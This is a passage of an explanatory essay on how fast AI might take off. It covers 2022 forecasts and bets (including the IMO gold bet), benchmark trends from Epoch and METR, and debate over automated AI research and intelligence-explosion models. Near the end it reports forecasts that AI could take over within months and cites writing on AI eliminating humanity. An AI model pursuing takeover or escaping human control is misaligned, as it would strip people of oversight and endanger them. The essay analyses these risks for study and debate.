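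- a conversational program that keeps track of long-term context and doesn't fall into repeated patterns: in a laboratory no earlier than 2023, in products in 2025
- a robot that can get around almost any American home: in a laboratory no earlier than 2026, affordable no earlier than 2035
- a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog: no earlier than 2048
- a robot that understands its own existence, or that of people, as a six-year-old understands people: not before 2050

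Brooks's best evidence was the record of predictions about self-driving cars. In 2017 he had collected 23 of them from industry leaders. By the start of 2022, the dates for 17 of them had passed, and none of those 17 had come true or come close. In 2019 Musk had promised a million self-driving Tesla taxis by the end of 2020, but there were none by then. Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee had doubted the promise enough to agree to eat however many there were.

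The September essayist thought self-driving cars were the wrong comparison. A car that drives well 99 percent of the time is useless, the essayist argued, and the last fraction of a percent may be extremely hard. The car's software also has to respond immediately while running on a small computer. A company, however, could use an AI that takes ten seconds to answer and needs someone to check its work. This argument works well for research assistants but is weaker for AI that has to act on its own in the physical world.

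| Who | When in 2022 | Forecast | Main premise | Speed of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks | January | Dog-like robot no earlier than 2048 | Perception and deployment are much harder than people think | New technology spreads slowly |
| Marcus | March | No date | Neural networks need symbols to be reliable | Not discussed |
| Yudkowsky | April and June | No date, almost certain disaster | Developers get only one critical try | Rapid gains in ability |
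| De Freitas | May | No date | What remains is mostly scale and engineering | Not discussed |
| LeCun | May | Unpredictable | An unknown number of concepts are missing | Not discussed |
| Cotra | August | Median about 2040 | Automating AI research may be enough | Feedback from automated research |
| September essayist | September | About 2030 | Simple designs already do too much | Did not claim to know |
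| Barnett | December | Median about 2047, mode about 2035 | Models reason better than he had thought, but delays are likely | Output eventually grows over 30% in a year |

Marcus and LeCun were arguing about timelines. If they were right, AGI would take longer to arrive, but the takeoff could still be abrupt. LeCun's view fits Yudkowsky's fast takeoff rather well. If AI lacks a few concepts and someone suddenly finds the last one, ability might jump more sharply than it would through steady scaling. Brooks's doubts also apply to the speed of takeoff, because his reasons for delay still hold after a breakthrough. Someone has to build, test and sell the machines, and they have to work in homes with stairs and clutter.

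### The Olympiad bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students have two sessions of four and a half hours each to solve six problems. Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed in November 2021 whether AI could win a gold medal at the IMO, and Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the terms of their bet in February. Christiano gave less than an 8 percent chance, and Yudkowsky more than 16 percent, that an AI built before one of the 2022 to 2025 Olympiads could win gold at that Olympiad under the contest's time limits.

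They staked no money. If Yudkowsky won, he would get one "bit" of credit. A bit is a factor of two, and his probability was twice Christiano's:

16% / 8% = 2

If no AI won gold, the credit would go to Christiano, but much less of it, because both men had thought that outcome likely:

92% / 84% ≈ 1.1

This is about an eighth of a bit. Under this rule, an observer who initially trusted the two equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold medal. A commenter thought this update was far too strong and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed, because he and Yudkowsky had each thought about the question for only a few hours.

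He also forecast a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. That normally meant the sixth, but a rule substituted the third in certain cases, because some problems that are hard for people are easy for computers. He thought gold was a noisier target because a medal sometimes takes only four or five of the six problems, and with several yearly attempts, one year's problems might happen to suit a machine.

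The Olympiad was only distantly related to Yudkowsky and Christiano's main disagreement. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that he had first named several things that looked likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling in four years before the world ends. Christiano responded by offering a 25 percent chance that automation would cause four consecutive years of economic growth above 10 percent before 2045. Four years of 10 percent growth make an economy 46 percent larger, so this condition is easier to meet than the four-year doubling in his definition of slow takeoff. They didn't agree on terms, and Yudkowsky could hardly have collected on such a bet before 2045 unless the world was visibly ending.

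### How AI won the gold medal

In 2024 DeepMind's specialised mathematics programs scored 28 of 42 points at the Olympiad, a silver medal and one point short of gold, though they took up to three days on some problems. By early 2025 traders on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* were arguing about whether a new model could win the bet by solving the 2024 problems, whose answers might have been in its training data. Christiano told them he would judge only by the 2025 contest. Later criteria on Manifold allowed an AI to write many candidate proofs and select one, but counted only fully correct answers.

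In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had solved the first five problems and scored 35 points, which was exactly the threshold for gold according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). The Olympiad's coordinators graded DeepMind's answers, while three former medallists graded OpenAI's. OpenAI announced its result first, which annoyed some of the organisers. The Manifold price rose from around 40 percent shortly before the announcements to 93 percent. The market closed on 9 December as a win for Yudkowsky, which Christiano confirmed.

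In 2021 Steinhardt asked his doctoral student Alexander Wei, who later announced OpenAI's result, to predict AI's progress in mathematics by July 2025. Wei predicted a score of 30 percent on problems much easier than those in OpenAI's result, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic.

The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results with students' scores. A team of students would do far better if they had several days, worked together, received hints or submitted only their best attempt. The companies had also chosen their own conditions, and DeepMind, for example, gave its model a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general tips. These differences matter a great deal for ranking the models or comparing them with students, but less for the bet, because its criteria expressly allowed an AI to choose among its own attempts.

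The problems were also unusually easy. A commenter under *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025) noted that, on one scale of difficulty, this was the first contest in 20 years with five fairly easy problems. Christiano had warned that this kind of luck could decide the bet. His other forecast, about the hardest problem, held up. Neither company's model solved the sixth problem in 2025. DeepMind's programs had solved the sixth in 2024, but that year the sixth was algebra and the third was combinatorics, so the third counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule. The programs did not solve it.

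### What the gold medal says about takeoff

Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. The second change multiplies the odds of a hard takeoff by 2.3, slightly more than the credit he had promised Yudkowsky. He reasoned that an early gold would suggest that progress depends on whether anyone makes a serious effort, and would count against slow, smooth scaling.

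The way it happened only partly supports that conclusion. Progress looks fairly gradual, since silver came a year before gold, and gold came in the last year that counted, when AI companies were already spending heavily on mathematical reasoning. One commenter had said in 2022 that a win that year should change people's minds more than a win in 2025. But few people had expected the winner to be a general language model without mathematical tools. OpenAI said it had used general methods, chiefly reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and letting the model work on each problem for hours.

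Yudkowsky's win also did little to favor his theory over others. Another commenter believed that most people in deep learning would have given a probability above 16 percent, and many of them expected nothing like a hard takeoff. Christiano said the bet would show little about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on theorem proving. He had misjudged one contest, and two probabilities about school mathematics are very little evidence about whether AI will take a day or a decade to go from human level to superintelligence.

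### The other bets

On 9 April 2022 Barnett and his fellow researcher Tamay Besiroglu responded to a LessWrong post that gave more than a 30 percent chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. They offered to bet people with short timelines up to $1,000, at even odds, that no more than one of seven events would happen before 2026. The events included very high scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming; an Olympiad gold medal; a training run costing $1 billion; a robot that could do the dishes as fast as a person; and a Tesla that drove itself with almost no serious mistakes.

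Barnett conceded in March 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out and almost three years early. He was right to concede, because AI had passed the mathematics score by the end of 2024 and won its gold medal in 2025. He and Besiroglu had underestimated how fast AI would improve at examinations. The result does not support forecasts about robots or cars, because any two of the seven events were enough to decide the bet, and so it depended on the easiest two. The warning about extreme danger covered 2025 to 2029, so that claim is still open.

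Marcus made his offer to Musk at the end of May 2022, after Musk tweeted that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Marcus proposed $100,000, and other people soon raised the total to $500,000. He listed five things that AI would be unable to do in 2029:

1. watch a film and explain accurately what is going on
2. read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters
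3. work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
4. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
5. turn ordinary written proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Musk would win if AI managed three of the five tasks. He never accepted, but that doesn't show what he believed, since $500,000 was a trivial sum to him. The offer is still useful because it turned Marcus's general complaint into a claim that could be proved wrong. Only the kitchen task needs a body, so AI could manage three without a robot. "Reliably" and "bug-free" would be hard to judge, since a system that is right 98 percent of the time might pass with one judge and fail with another.

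Alexander's bet was smaller and had a clearer outcome. He had found that DALL-E 2 made mistakes in pictures with several parts, such as putting an object in the wrong character's hands. A reader called Vitor thought this revealed a deep weakness, because such programs did not understand how the parts of a description fit together. In June 2022 Alexander bet him $100 that the best image generator of June 2025 could handle five awkward prompts, such as a fox wearing lipstick in the arms of an astronaut. The program would make ten pictures for each prompt, and Alexander would win if at least three prompts each produced a picture that was right in every detail.

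Alexander announced victory in September 2022, after three months, using pictures from Google's Imagen. But Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced the human characters with robots, and Vitor and many readers thought the pictures didn't meet the terms anyway. Alexander withdrew the claim. In 2025 a version of ChatGPT that could draw handled all five prompts, and Vitor conceded.

Alexander correctly predicted that the weakness would go away within three years, but he was badly wrong when he claimed it had gone after three months. The outcome doesn't show that size alone removed it, because the winning system made its pictures with a language model and differed from DALL-E 2 in much more than scale.

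### Which claims had held by late 2026

AI has not hit a wall where Marcus expected it to. It has gone from failing at school mathematics to solving nearly all the problems in FrontierMath, and language models won Olympiad gold without an attached symbolic program. The previous year's result partly supports him, because DeepMind won silver by combining a language model with software that checks formal proofs. His complaint about reliability has held up better than his forecast. Companies still ask people to check what AI produces, though there has been some progress. Wei said OpenAI's model recognized that it had no correct solution to the sixth Olympiad problem and didn't pretend to have one.

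De Freitas was right that large neural networks had a long way to go, but "all about scale" describes the years since 2022 poorly unless scale includes much more than size. Reinforcement learning and longer working time contributed a great deal, and both were closer to his list of things to fix than to his slogan. LeCun could call them missing concepts that have since been found, while de Freitas could call them engineering. LeCun never said how many concepts were missing, so we can't tell from the record which of them is right.

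Two of the September essayist's predictions have come true. Models moved beyond a fixed amount of computation per answer, and a shortage of text had not stopped progress by 2025. The essayist also doubted that existing transformers would lead all the way to transformative AI. That question is still open, as is the forecast for 2030. In December 2022, a sceptical commenter under Barnett's post complained that no version of GPT could order a USB stick online. Another commenter expected this to work by the end of 2024. OpenAI released an agent that could shop on websites about a month after that date, in January 2025.

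There has been no year of 30 percent growth, but Barnett did not expect one this early. Cotra's date is also still too far away to judge. Yudkowsky's central claim is about an AI more powerful than any that exists, so nothing since 2022 could have confirmed it. Christiano's reply has gained some support, because failures such as the attack on Hugging Face happened early enough for people to study them, though this doesn't show whether developers will learn enough from them.

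Brooks has the most mixed record, and he grades his own predictions. In 2018 he predicted that AI's next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. In January 2022 he called transformers a derivative of deep learning and said he would probably have to give himself a bad grade if nothing better came along. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, counted language models as the next big thing and called the prediction correct, though he admitted he had not known what it would be. But language models are deep learning, so by his 2022 standard he should have given himself a bad grade.

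Brooks's predictions about robots and self-driving cars have been much more accurate. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) reported that no laboratory had yet shown a robot that could get around an ordinary cluttered home, and that robots which help elderly people wash or get out of bed were nowhere near ready. Waymo's driverless taxis were running in several American cities, but with people on call to help when they got stuck. His date for a robot that seems as intelligent as a dog is 2048, so that prediction can't be judged yet. He now thinks some of his 2018 dates for robots were too optimistic.

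## Progress measured since 2022 and what each meaning of fast takeoff requires

AI improved faster after 2022 than many critics expected, but rapid progress counts as a fast takeoff only in Shapiro's loose sense. Each older definition requires a particular kind of evidence.

| Meaning | What would show a fast takeoff | What people can measure before AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | A short time between human-level AI and superintelligence | Nothing directly, so researchers use models |
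| Discontinuity | One system far above the previous trend | Test scores over time |
| Locality | One project that outgrows all the others | How often the lead changes, and how far rivals lag |
| Economic growth | World output doubles in one year with no earlier four-year doubling | Growth in output, and AI's effect on companies |

Duration is the hardest of these to measure because it is counted from the arrival of human-level AI, and people disagree about whether that has happened. Those who think it hasn't have nothing to measure yet. According to the economics blog Noahpinion, AGI or superintelligence is "certainly here", yet "the world remains much the same". On that view, a takeoff may already be under way without dramatic change.

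### Jumps and faster trends

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to follow progress over longer periods. The index uses nearly 40 benchmarks and gives each model a single score.

According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Over the two years from April 2024, the old rate would give a gain of 16 points, while the new rate gives 30. The 14-point difference equals almost two years of progress at the old rate. The faster rise was still gradual. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024.

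OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and 96 days later its o1 scored 142.7. At 8 points a year, the record would have risen by about 2 points in that time. The other 4 points equal six months of progress at that rate, which makes this a six-month discontinuity by Grace's measure. A ten-year discontinuity would have required a sudden gain of 80 points.

The ECI has no natural unit, however. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures capability as the exponential of the score, so a steady gain of 14 points a year becomes a more than millionfold improvement every year. The index shows that progress has kept to a trend, but not how much more intelligent the models have become.

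METR uses a unit that is easier to understand, the time a task takes a skilled person. It times people on a set of tasks and has each model attempt the same tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts this horizon for OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes of human work.

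The longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. By April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead thought it was doubling about every four months (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Starting from 110 minutes, the horizon would reach about 6 hours after a year at the slower rate and 15 hours at the faster one. Epoch AI dates a 40 percent acceleration in this measure to October 2024, so here too the trend became steeper without an obvious jump.

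METR's original tasks all involved software or research, a limitation that *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) acknowledges. The longest took people 16 hours, so the tasks are little use for comparing models that can do nearly all of them. METR (2026) later re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks, and most results stayed within the earlier margins of error. That makes the measurements more credible, but it doesn't show how they relate to a takeoff. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) says that nobody knows what horizon would let an AI company do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would.

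No trend before AGI can settle what happens after it. Yudkowsky expected the real jump to come once AI could do AI theory as human researchers do. A smooth rise up to that point is compatible with his view, with Christiano's, and with progress that slows as the remaining problems get harder.

### The lead among AI companies

Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counted 12 changes of leader among AI companies between March 2023 and June 2026, or about one every three months. The count is approximate because Globaia's scores differ from Epoch's own. If one project were outgrowing the rest, the same company would keep setting records by widening margins.

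Some of these changes may not be real. In Epoch's data, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record from o1 on 31 March 2025 and lost it to o3 after 16 days. Gemini's lead over o1 was only 2 points, and the margins of error for the two scores overlap.

Open models, which anyone can download, are also fairly close behind the best closed models. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI found in May 2026 that they lagged by four months. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite this finding in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), where they suggest that the spread of AI could help keep any one group from becoming too powerful.

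A local takeoff would require one company to pull away from the others, and so far none has. But the comparison covers only models that outsiders can test, and companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them. The same delay could matter much more during a takeoff. If AI research sped up tenfold, a rival four months behind would be missing as much progress as now takes 40 months.

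### World output

World output usually grows by about 3 percent a year, or 13 percent in four years, far short of the doubling that Christiano's slow takeoff requires.

AI has had little visible effect on that rate. Cunningham and colleagues describe its measured contribution to output as small compared with its measured capabilities. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8 percent over the next three years.

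Output statistics miss some benefits, because people value chatbots at considerably more than the companies earn from them. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, which is the dividing line between slow and fast takeoff in the simple model in which AI replaces human workers. But sales of a new product can triple each year for several years without becoming a large part of the economy.

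Ordinary economic growth is weak evidence about which kind of takeoff is coming. It shows that no slow takeoff has got far by Christiano's measure, but the economy would also look fairly ordinary before a fast takeoff, or if no takeoff were coming at all.

### How much AI research AI does

Good's feedback loop might begin inside AI companies long before it affected the economy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's staff moving from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write entire files. By Anthropic's figures, which Chan and colleagues reproduce, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that it completes the work with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.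 Anthropic used its own models to rate this work.

The gain in research speed depends on how much of the researchers' time AI saves. If that 26 percent of the work used to take up 26 percent of their time and now took none, research would go only about 35 percent faster (1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35). The gain could be smaller if people spent time checking the results, or larger if AI also helped with the remaining work.

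In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. Two months later, METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, which put the company five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

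The two findings may be compatible, since much of METR's range lies below two and a recent doubling might not yet count as sustained. Even if the pace of progress doubled and stayed there, that would not be a takeoff, since it would only fit ten years of progress into five.

### Claims that self-improvement has begun

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement (RSI) "is starting to happen across the industry". The writer Ramez Naam disagreed that month in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, pointing out that results on OpenAI's real research tasks looked flat. According to *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill".

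Much of this disagreement is about what the term means. According to a METR note (2026), some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential, or for a process that no longer needs people. Amodei's claim is easy to defend in the loosest sense, which would also cover chips that help engineers design better chips.

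*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a stricter test: each system in a continuing series must help build a successor that is better at improving AI. The successor must either achieve a similar gain with less work or a larger gain with the same resources. Anthropic's 26 percent figure doesn't measure whether this is happening. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise warns that AI can take on more of the research without starting a sustained process of improvement.

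### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the disputed term and ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stayed constant. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration", and it requires:

return to research × effect of better AI on research × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

They estimate each part separately:

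- The return to research is how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so it is about 1.
- The effect of better algorithms on AI is about 6.5. In practice, tripling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 7 points to a model's ECI score.
- The effect of better AI on research is largely unknown. It must exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, for the product to exceed 1.

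One extra ECI point would therefore have to make research about 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain, which is about 9 percent per point when compounded over the 16 points. At 15 percent per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

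The fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from staff judging their own productivity. Spreading the gain evenly over all 16 points could also hide a recent change. If the last 8 points had produced the entire gain, the recent effect would be 19 percent a point, above the threshold. With a twofold gain, it would be 9 percent again. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

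The answer is just as sensitive to the return to research. Chan and colleagues use historical estimates for three areas of AI research, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. At 1.9, the threshold falls to about 8 percent per point, and the feedback would already be strong enough. These estimates don't fit Cunningham's formula exactly, because they count researchers but leave out computing power.

The paper by Chan and colleagues attracted attention partly because its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI's productivity gains have not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it. They rely on Cunningham's paper for that judgement, so it isn't independent confirmation.

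### What could stop the loop

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples, in response to claims that agents find only the low-hanging fruit. Their argument allows for a burst of progress that soon ends. If two processes each used half the computing power needed to train a model, and AI could improve only one of them, training would still need at least half as much computing power as before. Progress might look explosive until only the process that AI could not improve was left.

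Computing power could have the same effect. The limited data available suggest that software improvements alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if researchers must run larger experiments as models grow. If they can learn enough from small experiments, the limit on computing power matters much less. Chan and colleagues found evidence on both sides.

Cunningham and colleagues think AI research could also accelerate without faster gains in AI's broader usefulness. Their reason is that AI learns quickly where it can check its own answers, as in programming and mathematics, and improving algorithms is often that kind of task.

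*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) goes further and disputes the common assumption that general superintelligence will arrive soon after AI research is automated. In *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, Reed argues that AI can become good at solving problems only by encountering them, which requires slow and expensive work in the real world. This is a good reason to doubt that a system inside a data centre would become superhuman at everything, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would at programming, persuasion or other tasks for which companies already have plenty of data.

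### From automated research to superintelligence

Chan and colleagues also estimate how quickly progress might accelerate once AI does all AI research. They assume that the number of effective AI researchers grows in proportion to the quality of the software. At present, software improvements double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. With an average of the historical estimates, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last:

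4.5 + 3.4 + 2.6 + 2.0 + … months

Nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as today. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

This is Chalmers's speed explosion with different numbers. If the pattern continued forever, software would become infinitely good in less than 19 months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware has a maximum speed. Training time would limit progress much earlier, since training runs can take three months or more and the third doubling already takes less than that. Developers might get around this by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one.

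The result is also very sensitive to the return to research. In two of the three areas, the 90 percent interval for that return includes values below 1, and one interval goes down to 0.38. If the return were about 0.6, each doubling could take 31 percent longer than the last, and the same nine doublings would take more than 12 years. The historical data come from a period when computing power was growing rapidly, which may have made researchers look more productive than they were.

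Even if 17 months is right, converting it into a takeoff time in Bostrom's sense requires knowing how many doublings of software quality separate human-level AI from superintelligence, and nobody knows that. If nine were enough, the takeoff would be moderate by his definition. Almost no version of this calculation gives a takeoff of minutes or days from today's starting point. But the early doublings might happen before AI reached human level at everything, which would make the final stage much shorter.

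### Forecasts after METR's November estimate

METR's estimate led several forecasters to expect automated research sooner. Lifland and colleagues now think an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the group's shortest timeline, gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of it arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and says people are reacting to things Anthropic and OpenAI had already disclosed.

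Christiano's change is more surprising because he was the leading gradualist. According to Mowshowitz, he now expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to pause.

Christiano's slow takeoff always included rapid progress in AI, but if he is right, little time remains for the economic growth his definition requires. If world output doubled during 2028, the takeoff would count as slow only if output had already doubled over an earlier four-year period, such as 2024 to 2027. After three years of 3 percent growth, output would have to rise by 83 percent in 2027 alone. Without that rise, the takeoff would be fast by his definition, unless superintelligence took several years to affect output and a four-year doubling came first.
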